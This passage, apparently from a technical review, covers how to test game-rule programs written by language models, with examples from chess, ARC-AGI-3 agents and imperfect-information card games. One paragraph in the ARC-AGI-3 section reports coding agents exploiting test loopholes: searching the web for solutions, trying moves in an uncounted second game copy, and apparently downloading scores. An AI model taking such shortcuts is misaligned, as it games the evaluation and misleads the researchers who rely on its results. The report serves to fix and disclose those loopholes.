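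F1 = 2 × coverage × precision / (coverage + precision)

Suppose the reference has 10 transitions and the generated model has 20, of which 8 match. Coverage is 8/10, or 0.8, precision is 8/20, or 0.4, and F1 is 0.53. The researchers matched states and actions that had different names, and compared each pair of models over the first three moves.

Some mismatches were plainly errors. In one bidding game, Claude Opus 5 added bids that the scenario explicitly ruled out, and its model of the game grew to 101 states. A planner using that model could choose a bid that doesn't exist. A checklist of required and forbidden content passed all 135 game models, including this one.

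Other mismatches may be harmless. For example, one model might represent a tie and its resolution as two states and another as a single state, even though both models give players the same choices and payoffs. The score penalizes such differences. Three of the ten hand-written toy models scored between 0.68 and 0.78, which Djaffal and colleagues attribute to those models being more detailed than the reference. The score also depends heavily on the method of comparison. A second method in their appendix, which compares collections of features, gives the same game models an average F1 of about 0.72.

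When all five language models departed from the reference in the same game, the researchers took this as a sign that the game can reasonably be modeled in several ways. The evidence on correlated errors suggests that the language models could also have misread the game in the same way, and we can't tell from the score alone which explanation is right.

The figure of 28 out of 135 is therefore better read as agreement with one author than as the share of correct models. A tester can judge a mismatch by looking for a sequence of actions after which the two models offer different choices, payoffs or information. If no such sequence exists, the models differ only in representation. Otherwise, the scenario's text may show which model is wrong, or it may allow both. Djaffal and colleagues did not measure whether the differences changed a planner's decisions.

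### Ambiguous rules and conflicts with recordings

Even short rules can be ambiguous. "Four in a row wins" leaves unclear whether five in a row also wins. A Connect Four player can make five by filling the gap between two pairs of discs. In Gomoku, where the goal is five in a row, some versions don't count six as a win. The missile program's specification didn't make clear which of two angles to compute. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but it changed some results under the program's rule for comparing rounded numbers.

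The first step in resolving an ambiguous rule is to write down each reading and find a legal position where the readings give different results. If the real task is available, someone can play that position and see which result occurs, which can be much faster than waiting for the position to come up by chance. In an OpenWorld experiment with 108 possible versions of a rule, choosing actions that separated the remaining versions identified the right one after 11 transitions on average. Random actions failed to identify it in two of five cases. If no one can play the position, the person responsible for the rules has to decide. The answer then becomes a new numbered rule with its own test.

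Rules can also contradict the recordings. Suppose a recorded Connect Four game continues after a player has completed a line in the top row. Before changing the program, a tester should rule out simpler explanations:

1. The recording may be wrong or misread. For example, it may list the rows from top to bottom.
2. It may come from another version of the game.
3. The software that produced it may have a bug, perhaps the same `range(5)`.

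If the recording is accurate and comes from the environment where the planner will play, the program should follow the recording, even if the environment has a bug, because the planner's moves have to work there. If the environment's owners plan to fix the bug, the program should follow the written rules instead, and the planner should not be used until the fix is made. Either way, the tester should correct the written rule or discard the recording so that the tests no longer contradict each other. The program should not include a special case for one recorded game, because that would hide the conflict.

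The written rules are usually the better guide to situations the recordings don't cover. In the OpenWorld experiments, a model given the rules wrote programs that got every probe right. With 1,000 random transitions and no rules, the same model's programs got 43% right, and a larger model's got 33%. But if recordings have shown one written rule to be wrong, it is worth testing related rules from the same source in the real task before a planner relies on them.

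## Building and repairing the program when rules are missing

A program can fail a test on recorded games because the written rules leave something out. The language model then has to infer the missing rule from the recordings, which it never did in Aguilar Martín's experiments with a chess variant. But agents that play ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games without instructions, often work out enough about a game to finish it.

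### One omitted rule

Aguilar Martín tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 mini and the larger GPT-5.4, by giving them the rules of the five-by-five chess game without the piece-count tiebreak at move 100. The models also received recorded examples and repaired their programs in the usual loop. Aguilar Martín then read the code to check for the tiebreak, and had a planner using the program play against a planner using the true rules.

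The examples came from five sources:

- **Random games.**
- **Competent games**, played by planners.
- **Aggregated games.** A planner played with the current faulty program, and the true game supplied the correct results for the positions it reached. These examples joined the earlier ones, and the cycle ran three times.
- **Artificial positions**, which Aguilar Martín constructed so that the tiebreak would apply.
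- **Real positions** from legal games in which the tiebreak applied.

GPT-5.4 mini wrote the programs except where the table names the larger model. An even score in play is 0.5.

| Examples | Transitions involving the tiebreak | Accuracy | Score in play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random games | 0 | 1.000 | 0.28 |
| Competent games | about 2 | 0.9996 | 0.28 |
| Aggregated games | 3 to 11 | 0.994 to 0.997 | 0.28 to 0.42 |
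| Artificial positions | 120 | 0.916 | 0.35 |
| Artificial positions, GPT-5.4 | 120 | 0.004 | 0.05 |
| Real positions | 54 | 0.959 | 0.35 |
| Real positions, GPT-5.4 | 54 | 0.959 | 0.42 |
| Artificial positions, with the tiebreak added to the rules | 120 | 1.000 | 0.53 |

No program contained the tiebreak until the written rules included it. GPT-5.4 mini then coded it correctly on the first attempt. The game-playing scores are imprecise because most rows report a single program playing 30 or 40 games. A score of 0.28 over 40 games is consistent with a true value from 0.16 to 0.43.

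The artificial positions did the most harm. They can't occur in a legal game, and Aguilar Martín thinks that GPT-5.4 broke correct parts of its program while trying to fit them. The evidence for this explanation is weak, because one of the three rounds with aggregated games also produced a program with zero accuracy, a result the table leaves out. But neither model learned the rule from the artificial positions, so there is little reason to risk using them.

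A larger experiment makes it unlikely that the programs lacked the tiebreak just because the recorded games happened to contain no example of it. Each model wrote 20 programs from 40 games, 20 from 120 and 20 from 200, and every round of repair drew fresh games. All 120 programs lacked the tiebreak. The chance that a first batch of 200 games contained no example was only 0.6%, and later rounds brought the total to as many as 1,400 games.

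The models barely saw those examples, however. The messages about failed tests cut off every line at 200 characters and left out the expected values. The first prompt showed only the first 30 transitions, and the tiebreak can't apply before move 100. Aguilar Martín corrected the messages, so that a failed test produced a line like this:

```
returns: expected={1: 1.0, 2: -1.0} got={1: 0.0, 2: 0.0}
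```

Each model then wrote six new programs, and all 12 still lacked the tiebreak. In nine cases the model had repaired everything else and accuracy stayed at about 0.999, while in the other three it ended between 0.11 and 0.59. Aguilar Martín reports this rerun for only one setting, so the faulty messages may have contributed to the failures in the table.

### Games with no written rules

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, released in March 2026, with 183 levels in total. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and has a few actions, such as pressing a button or clicking on a cell. The player gets no instructions on what the actions do or how to win. Later levels often add new mechanics.

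The score rewards finishing levels in few actions. Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026), in *Tycho*, give the formula for a completed level as

level score = min(115, 100 × (h / a)²)

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is roughly the median number that people needed on their first try. An agent that takes twice as many actions as people scores 25. An unfinished level scores 0.

The game score is a weighted average of the level scores, where level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. It can't exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight, expressed as a percentage. Suppose an agent completes the first two of three levels with half as many actions as a human. Both levels score 115, and the weighted average is (115 + 230 + 0) / 6 = 57.5. The completed levels have half of the total weight, so the game score is capped at 50.

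This score counts every experiment in the game as an action but doesn't count thinking or running code. An agent therefore has a reason to write a program and test its plans in it first.

### Exact replay

In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex an empty program template and no information about any game. The agent had to fill in the rules as it played, check the program against everything recorded so far, and use it to plan. With GPT-5.5 in May 2026, it finished 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12, compared with eight games and a score of 41.29 with GPT-5.4.

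The main check is exact replay. It builds the program's starting state for a level, feeds in the recorded actions one by one, and compares each predicted screen with the recorded one, cell by cell. It also compares the program's prediction of whether the level has ended with the recording.

The program keeps its own state throughout the replay, which matters when the screen doesn't show everything. Suppose a door opens on the third press of a button, and nothing on the screen counts the presses. The screen looks the same before the second press as before the third, so a program can't predict both results from the screen alone, but it can if it counts presses from the start of the level. If it counts wrongly, exact replay will expose the error as soon as the door opens at the wrong time.

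Rodionov's early test setup also had security holes. An agent could recover a game's real name and search the web for solutions, or start a second copy of the game and try out moves there without those moves counting. One agent appears to have downloaded a record of scores. Rodionov closed these holes and discarded the affected results. Anyone who gives a coding agent access to a real environment should look for similar shortcuts, because they let the agent succeed without inferring the rules.

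### What programs, simplification and replay add

A program can pass replay with a list of special cases instead of a general rule. To encourage general rules, Rodionov's software regularly prompted the agent to simplify its program by removing distinctions that the evidence didn't require, replacing separate cases with shared rules, and keeping the layout of each level apart from the mechanics common to all levels. For example, separate rules for red, blue and green keys might become one rule that a key opens doors of its own color.

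In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (July 2026), Rodionov measured what each part of the agent contributes by comparing four versions. The simplest kept only a written description of the game, though it could still run short scripts. The second also had to maintain a program. The third added the simplification prompts, and the fourth added exact replay, a fixed program structure, and supporting tools. "High" and "extra high" are settings for how much the language model reasons.

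| Language model and effort | Text only | Program | Program and simplification | Program, simplification and replay | Token cost of the replay version relative to text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 | 1.8 times |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 | 2.1 times |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 | 3.2 times |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 | 3.3 times |

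The version with replay scored highest in every row, beating the version with simplification alone by 0.6 to 8.6 points. Requiring a program without adding the other parts helped in only one row. Simplification raised the score in three rows but lowered it in the weakest setting, perhaps because that agent kept reorganizing a program it didn't yet understand.

These results come from one run per game and setting, and luck can affect them a lot. In one game, the replay version scored 4.76 with the strongest setting but between 47 and 100 with the other three. The last step also changed several things at once, so its benefit may not come from replay alone. The language model had a larger and more consistent effect. The average score across the four versions rose from 34 in the top row to 73 in the bottom row.

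A follow-up compared the text-only and replay versions using GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model. At extra-high effort, the replay version scored 98.97 and the text-only version 92.34. At maximum effort, the replay version scored 98.77 and the text-only version 95.97, and both finished every level. The replay version still took fewer actions at that setting (7,758 versus 10,111 in total), but it used 3.4 times as many tokens.

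### Replay accuracy, untried actions and goals

In Rodionov's comparison, the agent was told to run the replay check but could skip it. Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues (2026) made the check compulsory in *Twin*. Their software blocks every action in the real game until the program reproduces all recorded transitions. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the system scored 93.3 on the public games, while the same coding agent scored 61.1 without it.

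That difference overstates the value of replay, because the version without replay also lacked the planner and the exploration tools. Rodionov's text-only agent scored 92.34 with the same language model. The two setups differ in many ways, but good prompts and notes may account for much of the gain.

Skoutnev and colleagues also tested how well the finished programs generalize. They returned each game to situations the agent had visited and tried actions it had never taken there. The programs had predicted 99.4% of recorded transitions exactly, but only 70.1% of the untried ones. In one game, the program reproduced 712 of 713 recorded transitions but predicted only 9.9% of the untried ones correctly.

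Some of these errors were trivial, since a single wrong cell out of 4,096 counts as a failure. In another game, the program got 43% of the untried transitions wrong, but 90% of the wrong cells were in 11 cells of a progress bar. The 70.1% figure therefore understates how much of the mechanics the programs got right, though replay alone would not have revealed any of these errors.

Lehmann and colleagues found that better replay doesn't guarantee better play either. They compared four arrangements, using Claude Opus 4.8.

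| Who writes the program | Predictions that matched the next screen | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No one | – | 79.07 |
| The playing agent, when it chooses | 13.9% | 85.36 |
| A separate agent, when the playing agent asks | 16.2% | 88.49 |
| A separate agent, automatically after a failed check | 88.1% | 83.07 |

Automatic repair produced by far the most accurate programs, but the agent scored higher when it could decide when to ask for one. Each arrangement had only one run, and a different selection of games could account for the differences among the three that use a program.

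In a game about moving colored blocks with a gripper, an accurate program wasn't enough to finish a level. The program reproduced the observed moves, but no one had yet seen a level end, so the agent had to guess the goal. It guessed one goal after another, used the program to plan a route to each, and carried out the plan. After 314 actions it had not finished a single level. Each action provided evidence about the mechanics, but the agent could confirm a goal only by completing a level.

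By November 2026, scores on the public games no longer distinguished these arrangements. Lehmann and colleagues repeated the comparison three times with each of four newer models: OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. The agents finished 1,196 of 1,200 games, and every combination of model and arrangement averaged at least 98.68, including those without a program.

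With the two GPT-6.2 models, agents that had a program still needed about 3% to 6% fewer actions than agents without one. With Claude Fable 5.2, agents with automatic repair needed 12% to 14% fewer actions than agents in the other arrangements. Automatic repair cost about three to seven times as much as playing without a program, depending on the language model.

A model can score well on public games partly because it is already familiar with them. Rodionov warns that GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the games, so its training data may include material about them. Skoutnev and colleagues put the end of that data in February 2026, a month before the games appeared, which would make this less likely. The benchmark also has separate, unpublished games for testing whether an agent can handle games it hasn't seen.

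### Choosing actions that separate explanations

If an agent can act, it can gather evidence by trying an action for which two versions of its program predict different results, instead of waiting for that evidence to appear.

Lehmann and colleagues describe such a case in a level where pistons push pieces past obstacles. In the agent's program, all pistons extended downward, and a search through all 6,888 situations reachable in the program found no way to win. The agent then guessed that a piston extends away from the surface it is attached to. Under this rule there was a route to the goal, and its first action would also show which way the pistons pointed. The guess was right, and a later step confirmed that a piston could carry a piece upward. The agent finished in 45 actions, compared with 132 for people.

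The first action was a good experiment because it tested the new rule and made progress at the same time. Skoutnev and colleagues handle unknown goals in a similar way. Their software searches the program for reachable situations that look like progress, for example because a color disappears, and prefers those that take few actions to reach. The agent turns the best candidate into a rule for winning, which must not apply to any earlier screen on which the level continued. If the agent reaches the predicted situation and the level doesn't end, the software permanently excludes that candidate. The agent's first guess about the goal was right on 156 of the 179 levels it finished.

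Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, keep statistics on what has happened to each type of object after each action. In a deterministic game, the same action in the same situation can't have two results. If the statistics show two, the description of the situation must lack something. The system looks for a feature that separates the results, then ranks the remaining groups by

priority = 1 − m / (1 + n)

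where n is the number of observations in the group and m is how often the most common result occurred. A group with one observation has a priority of 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. After ten identical results, the priority falls to 1 − 10/11 ≈ 0.09. With three results of one kind and one of another, it is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. The system suggests experiments where evidence is scarce or contradictory.

Without these statistics, the score with Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 78.4 to 58.2, and the number of finished games fell from 20 to 12. Courtis and colleagues compared the two versions on nine games in which they had finished different numbers of levels. The full system observed 920 distinct effects in those games, and the reduced system observed 449. The full system included 99.9% of the effects it observed in its programs, and the reduced system included 96.4%. The reduced system therefore mostly lacked evidence rather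 than the ability to use it. However, an agent that gets further also meets more mechanics, so some of the difference in observed effects is a result of its progress rather than a cause.

### Why the chess repairs failed

The chess and ARC-AGI-3 results differ partly because they use different measures of success. Aguilar Martín counted a program as a failure if it lacked one particular rule. An ARC-AGI-3 agent succeeds by finishing levels, which it can do even if its program is wrong in many situations. The program could also lack a rare rule without anyone noticing.

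The test by Courtis and colleagues shows that the choice of experiments matters in ARC-AGI-3, but it can't fully explain the chess failures. After the error messages were corrected, the chess models had examples of the tiebreak and the expected results, and they still didn't write the rule.

In Rodionov's main study, every version of the agent also did better with a newer model and with more reasoning. But Rodionov's first agent finished eight ARC-AGI-3 games using GPT-5.4, the larger model in the chess experiments, so that model could infer at least some rules from play. Aguilar Martín didn't test newer models on the chess game, and current ones might well find the tiebreak.

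A rare exception may be harder to notice than a basic mechanic, though no study here tests this directly. The chess program without the tiebreak was right about nearly everything, and nothing in the written rules showed that a rule was missing. In ARC-AGI-3, an unknown mechanic often stops the agent from finishing the level, so the agent has to look for an explanation. In Aguilar Martín's earlier runs without any written rules, none of the chess programs passed, which suggests that starting without rules isn't easier than starting with incomplete ones.

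The chess models and Rodionov's agents also had different amounts of time and different tools. The chess models had at most 12 rounds of repair in the runs with real positions. Rodionov's agents could search their records and write their own analysis scripts, and half of their games lasted more than four hours. More reasoning raised the agents' scores, but no one has separated the effects of tools, time and choice of moves. A useful experiment would give a coding agent with GPT-5.4 the same chess recordings and incomplete rules, first without and then with permission to choose moves. Repeating it with a current model would show how much the model matters.

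### When no written rule explains a failed test

Suppose a recorded chess game reaches 100 moves and player 1 wins with five pieces against three, but the program returns a draw. If the recording is accurate, the written rules are probably incomplete.

1. **Check what the language model sees.** The message should contain the full state before the action, the action, the expected result and the program's result. Read the actual prompt, because a log may contain details that the prompt cuts off.
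2. **Collect similar cases, including ones that pass.** Here these are all recorded games that reached 100 moves. Some end in a draw and others in a win, so look for a feature that separates them. If two identical states lead to different results, the state probably lacks a variable, such as a move counter.
3. **Write down several explanations in words before changing the code.** The side with more pieces might win, player 1 might always win at the limit, or the side that made the last capture might win. Courtis and colleagues found that agents learned with fewer actions and repairs when they kept such notes alongside the program.
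4. **Find a case that separates the explanations.** If a game reaches the limit with equal pieces and player 2 made the last capture, the three explanations predict a draw, a win for player 1 and a win for player 2. The recordings may already contain such a game. If not, reach one through legal moves in the real task, and don't invent a position that could never arise.
5. **Add the surviving explanation to the written rules.** Ask the person responsible for the rules to confirm it, if there is one. Then have the language model revise the program from the complete rules. In Aguilar Martín's experiments this worked at the first attempt, while examples alone never did.
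6. **Replay all recordings from the start, then test on new games.** The replay shows whether the change broke something that used to work. The new games should include some in which the rule applies, and they must play no part in the repair.
7. **If no explanation survives, leave the test failing** instead of adding a special case. Record which situations the program can't predict, and don't let a planner rely on it there.

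## Games with hidden information and chance

Kuhn poker uses three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card. A player may bet one more chip, and the opponent then either matches the bet (calls) or folds. After a call, the higher card wins the pot.

Suppose the player to move holds the queen and the opponent has bet. The opponent has either the jack or the king. These two situations form an information set, the set of all situations that a player cannot tell apart. Folding loses one chip. Calling wins two chips against the jack and loses two against the king.

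Ordinary MCTS can't start from what the player sees, because the program needs both cards to simulate the game. Lehrach and colleagues therefore use information set Monte Carlo tree search (ISMCTS). Before each simulation, ISMCTS picks one complete state that fits what the player has seen. It keeps a single score for each action across the information set, since a player who can't see the opponent's card must act the same way whichever card it is.

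Code called the inference function supplies these states. If it returns the jack and the king equally often, calling averages zero chips and beats folding. If a bug makes it return the king every time, the planner calculates that calling always loses two chips, so it always folds.

### What transition tests leave out

A recorded transition contains the full state, with both cards face up. A test on it passes that state to functions such as `apply_action` and never calls the inference function, so the function that always returns the king can't fail the test. More generally, Aguilar Martín states that two games can have identical states, moves and rewards but differ in what the players see, so no set of transitions between full states shows which game is the real one.

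Aguilar Martín demonstrated this with masked tic-tac-toe, in which neither player can see the center square, even after someone has played there. GPT-5.4 wrote the program twice, once with the masking rule in the prompt and once without.

| Rules in the prompt | Correct transitions | Correct observations | Correct inferred states |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the masking rule | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Without it | 100% | 2% | 18% |

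Recorded observations would have exposed the missing rule, which affects almost all of them. More transitions would not have helped, as they might with a rule that rarely applies. The tests of Lehrach and colleagues also compare observations, and would have caught the missing mask immediately. But a program can show each player the right information and still have a faulty inference function, which needs its own test.

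The prompt can also cause failures of that test. In three games, Aguilar Martín saw inference functions crash and at first blamed the language model. The prompt had asked for a parameter called `observation`, which was also the name of a function that the code needed to call. Renaming the parameter stopped the crashes.

### Inferring the history or only the state

Lehrach and colleagues tried two kinds of inference function. The first returns a complete history, including the cards dealt and the opponent's moves. With the queen in hand and a bet on the table, one possible history is "deal the jack to the opponent, deal the queen to the player, the opponent bets". The program replays this history from the start, and the test checks that it reproduces everything the player saw and did:

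```python
def test_inference(seen, mine, player):
    # seen: what the player saw at each of their turns, including this one
    # mine: the player's own earlier actions
    history = resample_history(seen, mine, player)
    state, seen_again, mine_again = initial_state(), [], []
    for action in history:
        assert action in legal_actions(state)      # no card dealt twice
        if state["current_player"] == player:
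            seen_again.append(observation(state, player))
            mine_again.append(action)
        state = apply_action(state, action)
    seen_again.append(observation(state, player))
    assert seen_again == seen and mine_again == mine
```

A history that passes the check is possible under the program's rules, but it may be impossible in the real game if those rules are wrong. In new games, the function may return histories that contradict what the player saw. Replaying such a history still ends in a state that the program can reach, provided that the program rejects illegal actions.

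An inference function can also return possible histories with the wrong probabilities. Murphy mentions inference functions that failed to shuffle the cards. Such a function can pass every test, because the sorted order is one of the possible orders, but the planner searches as if the next card were known. A tester can find this error by calling the function many times with the same observations and counting how often each result occurs.

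Even a function with no bugs may assign inaccurate probabilities to the states when facing a particular opponent. Lehrach and colleagues assume that opponents choose among their legal actions at random, which makes the jack and the king equally likely after a bet. If an opponent bets with every king but only a third of jacks, a bet means the king three times out of four. Calling then loses one chip on average, the same as folding.

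The second kind of inference function returns only the current state. The test computes what the player would see in that state and compares it with what the player actually saw. This function is easier to write, but passing the test is weaker evidence that it is correct. For example, if the player holds the king, an impossible state in which both players hold the king would pass, because the player sees only their own card. A state that contradicts something from earlier in the game can also pass.

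### Training without the hidden cards

In the experiments described so far, the recordings showed every player's cards, although the planner couldn't see the opponent's cards during matches. Lehrach and colleagues call this open-deck training. In closed-deck training, the recordings contain only one player's own observations and actions.

Without full states, the program's transitions can't be compared with anything. The remaining tests are the history test above and a few random games to check for crashes. In the history test, the inference function encodes the observations as a history, and the program reconstructs the observations from it. Co-author Carter Wendelken says in the Snorkel AI talk that this test is weaker in some ways, although it runs all the generated code.

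Murphy gives an example of an error that this check misses, in which the program uses a six-sided die but the real game uses a four-sided one. The inference function can always return rolls from 1 to 4, so every observation matches, but the planner still accounts for fives and sixes, which cannot occur in the real game.

The probability of the history can distinguish the two programs. A program gives the observations at least as much probability as it gives any single history that reproduces them. (The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round.) Ten particular rolls are about 58 times more probable with the correct die, at (1/4)¹⁰, than with the wrong one, at (1/6)¹⁰. However, the repair loop uses only failed reconstructions and crashes, so it does not favor the correct die.

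### Accuracy in five games

Lehrach and colleagues tested the method on Bargaining, gin rummy, two games they invented called Quadranto and Hand of War, and Leduc poker, which has six cards, two rounds of betting and one shared card. The table shows accuracy on unseen play with inferred histories, and the average number of calls to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Game | Transitions, open deck | Inference, open deck | Calls, open deck | Inference, closed deck | Calls, closed deck |
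|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 98.3% | 100% | 23 | 67.4% | 88 |
| Leduc poker | 99.8% | 100% | 4 | 97.1% | 9 |
| Gin rummy | 74.6% | 53.8% | 500 | 9.5% | 500 |
| Quadranto | 100% | 98.6% | 6 | 95.2% | 99 |
| Hand of War | 98.1% | 93.6% | 144 | 82.1% | 338 |

With an open deck, every game except gin rummy reached 100% on the recordings used for repair. With a closed deck, Bargaining also reached 100% on its recordings but only 67.4% on new games, so five recorded games were too few.

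For gin rummy, the paper's text gives transition accuracies of 84% in training and 79% on unseen play, but its table gives 78% and 75%. The researchers attribute the errors to the scoring phase, in which players lay down combinations of cards, add up the remaining cards and check for special cases.

They also report that inferring histories worked slightly better than inferring states. The inference scores of the two designs aren't directly comparable, because the designs face different tests. On gin rummy, the functions that inferred only the state scored 95%, compared with 54% for those that inferred histories, but planners using the state functions still forfeited 96% of their games against the planner with the true code.

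### Match results

Each result below comes from 200 matches with inferred histories. The bargaining row gives the average payoffs of the planner and its opponent, the rows for the two card games with stakes give the planner's average gain, and the last two rows give wins, losses and draws.

| Game | Open deck, against Gemini | Open deck, against the true code | Closed deck, against Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
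| Bargaining | 8.9 to 4.0 | 7.8 to 5.4 | 7.1 to 6.5 |
| Leduc poker | +0.8 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Gin rummy | +121.8 | −115.6 | −17.2 |
| Quadranto | 166–26–8 | 17–10–173 | 140–48–12 |
| Hand of War | 68–118–14 | 51–133–16 | 95–67–38 |

In Bargaining, the planner using the generated program beat the one using the true code, but only the winner had a value function. The win therefore doesn't mean that the generated program was better than the real rules.

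Every gin rummy result in the paper equals 123 points times the difference in forfeit rates. Against the true code, for example, only the planner forfeited, and its 94% forfeit rate gives 0.94 × 123 = 115.62 points. Games that ended without a forfeit netted to zero, so these matches measured only which player forfeited first. With a closed deck, the planner forfeited 57% of its games against Gemini and lost on average, which contradicts the paper's claim that it continued to "beat or match" Gemini.

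Against a random player, the open-deck planner forfeited only 4% of gin rummy games when it went first and 13% when it went second. Random players seldom collect a hand good enough to end the round, so those games may rarely have reached the faulty scoring phase, though the paper doesn't test this explanation.

In Hand of War, the open-deck planner lost 118 games to Gemini, 50 of them by forfeit, and even lost to the random player by 119 games to 66. Lehrach and colleagues suggest that the closed-deck programs did better because Gemini was free to choose a simpler state. But open-deck planners that inferred only the state also did better, with no forfeits against Gemini and 122 wins to 52 losses against the random player, so faulty inferred histories are at least as likely an explanation.

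### Covering every information set

Aguilar Martín uses an inference function that returns the full list of possible states instead of a single sample. Whenever a test game reaches an information set, the test can compare this list with the true one. If the test games reach every information set, a function that passes is correct for all of them.

The formula for covering every written rule applies here too. If there are K information sets and a random game reaches the rarest with probability p, then for 95% confidence it is enough that

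N ≥ ln(K / 0.05) / p

Kuhn poker has 12 information sets, one for each combination of three cards and four betting situations in which a player has to decide. The rarest are those in which the first player has checked (passed without betting) and now faces a bet. Each of these occurs in 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12 of random games. The formula gives ln(240) × 12 ≈ 66 games, so the 80 that Aguilar Martín used were enough.

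Leduc poker has 576 information sets, and a random game reaches the rarest of them with a probability of about 0.00035. Covering all of them takes about 27,000 random games, but the test used 8,000. Aguilar Martín therefore looked at the 146 information sets that came up in 200 games between planners. The chance that 8,000 random games missed any of those 146 is at most 2.7%.

Planners may overlook situations that matter to stronger players, so Aguilar Martín also computed an approximate equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain much by changing only their own. When players follow these strategies, on average only 0.013% of their decisions fall in information sets that 8,000 random games miss. Random tests suit poker well because a long betting round requires repeated raises, and good players usually call or fold first.

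This argument doesn't directly apply to the functions of Lehrach and colleagues, which return one history at a time. Such a function can pass at every information set while always leaving out the same possible card.

### Beacon

Random tests do much worse in Aguilar Martín's game Beacon, where 2,000 random games missed an error that a single planned game exposed. Each of two players has a secret type, 0 or 1, and must survive eight steps. The safe moves alternate between 0 and 1, starting with 0 for type 0 and 1 for type 1. Any other move loses immediately. In the final round, each player guesses the opponent's type. If only one player guesses right, that player wins. Otherwise, the game is a draw.

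The guess is easy for anyone who has followed the game, because a player's first safe move reveals their type. The planted error was in the inference function, which returned the wrong type in the final round.

Random players choose a safe move half the time, so their games last about two moves on average. None of the 2,000 random games reached the final round, and the function passed all 8,156 checks. In real matches, a planner that knows its own type always survives. Two planners with the correct function drew all 1,200 of their games, and the planner with the faulty function lost all 1,200 of its games.

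The planned game that replaced one of the random ones reached two final-round positions. The function was wrong for both players in each position, so it failed four of the 8,190 checks and the test rejected it. One planned game was enough only because every planned game reaches the error. If just some of them did, the test would need more.

Whether random tests work depends on the length of the game. With four steps per player, 2,000 random games would miss the final round about 0.04% of the time. This rises to 61% with six steps and 97% with eight.

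### Testing chance events

A program that predicts a three when the real die shows a five may still be correct. Transition tests avoid rejecting such a program by replaying the recorded roll, but they don't check the probabilities. A program that treats a fair die as loaded would handle every recorded roll correctly, but its planner would rely on the wrong probabilities.

If the rules state the probabilities, a test can compare them with the program's list of outcomes and probabilities, with no need to roll anything. Otherwise, the tester has to compare frequencies. Suppose the program uses a fair die, and the real game produces these rolls:

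| Rolls | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Expected per face | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 15 | 22 | 18 | 16 | 20 | 29 | 20 | 6.5 |
| 600 | 75 | 110 | 90 | 80 | 100 | 145 | 100 | 32.5 |

The last column is the chi-squared statistic,

χ² = sum of (observed − expected)² / expected

For the first row, this is (25 + 4 + 4 + 16 + 0 + 81) / 20 = 6.5. A fair six-sided die gives a value above 11.07 only 5% of the time, so the 120 rolls don't contradict the program. The 600 rolls have the same proportions, but their value is 32.5, which a fair die would reach less than once in 100,000 tries. The program's die is wrong, and 120 rolls were too few to show it. Even with 600 rolls, the share of each face has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so a bias of one or two points would often go unnoticed.

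Errors about which outcomes are possible take fewer rolls to detect. If a program's die only goes up to five, a single recorded six proves the program wrong. In Murphy's example, the program's six-sided die would go ten rolls without a five or a six only 1.7% of the time, so ten such rolls of the real die cast doubt on the program.

The tester should count pairs of rolls as well as single rolls, because single rolls can have the right frequencies without being independent. A backgammon program that rolls one die and copies the result to the other has the right frequency for every face, but it rolls a double every turn instead of one turn in six. In card games, the probabilities depend on which cards are left, so the counts must come from comparable situations. A tester who runs 20 tests at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm, and can avoid most false alarms by using a threshold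 of 0.25% for each test.

Ordinary recordings may contain too few chance events to show how often each outcome occurs. Five games of Leduc poker, for example, include only five opening deals. If the real task allows saved states, the tester can estimate these frequencies by restoring one state and repeating the same action several hundred times. Restoring the state must not also restore the random number generator, or every repeat will give the same result. Dong and colleagues restored saved states to compare their Atari programs with the real emulator. In Montezuma's Revenge, the program put the player in the right place after 48.7% of the actions the planner chose.

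Much of a game with chance is still deterministic and can be tested exactly. *CASSANDRA* (2026) uses generated code only for the deterministic part, such as advancing the clock or paying fixed salaries.

### Programs that contain probabilities

*LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (Curtis, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes POMDP Coder, a system that writes programs whose functions draw random results. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of a task with hidden states and random outcomes. A language model writes separate programs for the starting state, transitions, observations and rewards, based on ten demonstrations by people.

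The system scores each program by coverage, the share of recorded outcomes to which the program gives a probability above zero. It estimates coverage by running the program many times and counts a recorded outcome as a failure if it never appears. A rare outcome can therefore be counted as a failure by chance, even when the program allows it. For example, an outcome with a probability of 1% will be missing from 100 runs 37% of the time.

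Coverage is also a very weak test. In one of the test problems, a tiger waits behind one of two doors, and an agent that listens hears it behind the correct door 85% of the time. A program that puts this figure at 50% also gets full coverage, since both sounds remain possible. Under the correct program, hearing the tiger on the left twice makes it 97% likely to be behind the left door, but under the other program listening provides no information, so the planner has no reason to listen. A frequency test easily distinguishes the two programs, because the 50% figure is not credible if 85 of 100 recorded sounds are correct.

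Curtis and colleagues acknowledge that coverage favors programs that allow too many outcomes, which makes the planner less efficient. They tried measures that compare whole distributions, but found them more prone to overfitting and harder for the language model to interpret. Their planners still matched or beat the alternatives, including direct play by a language model, in every simulated task. In a test with a real robot, the program learned from the demonstrations that an apple was always on a certain type of furniture, which narrowed the search.

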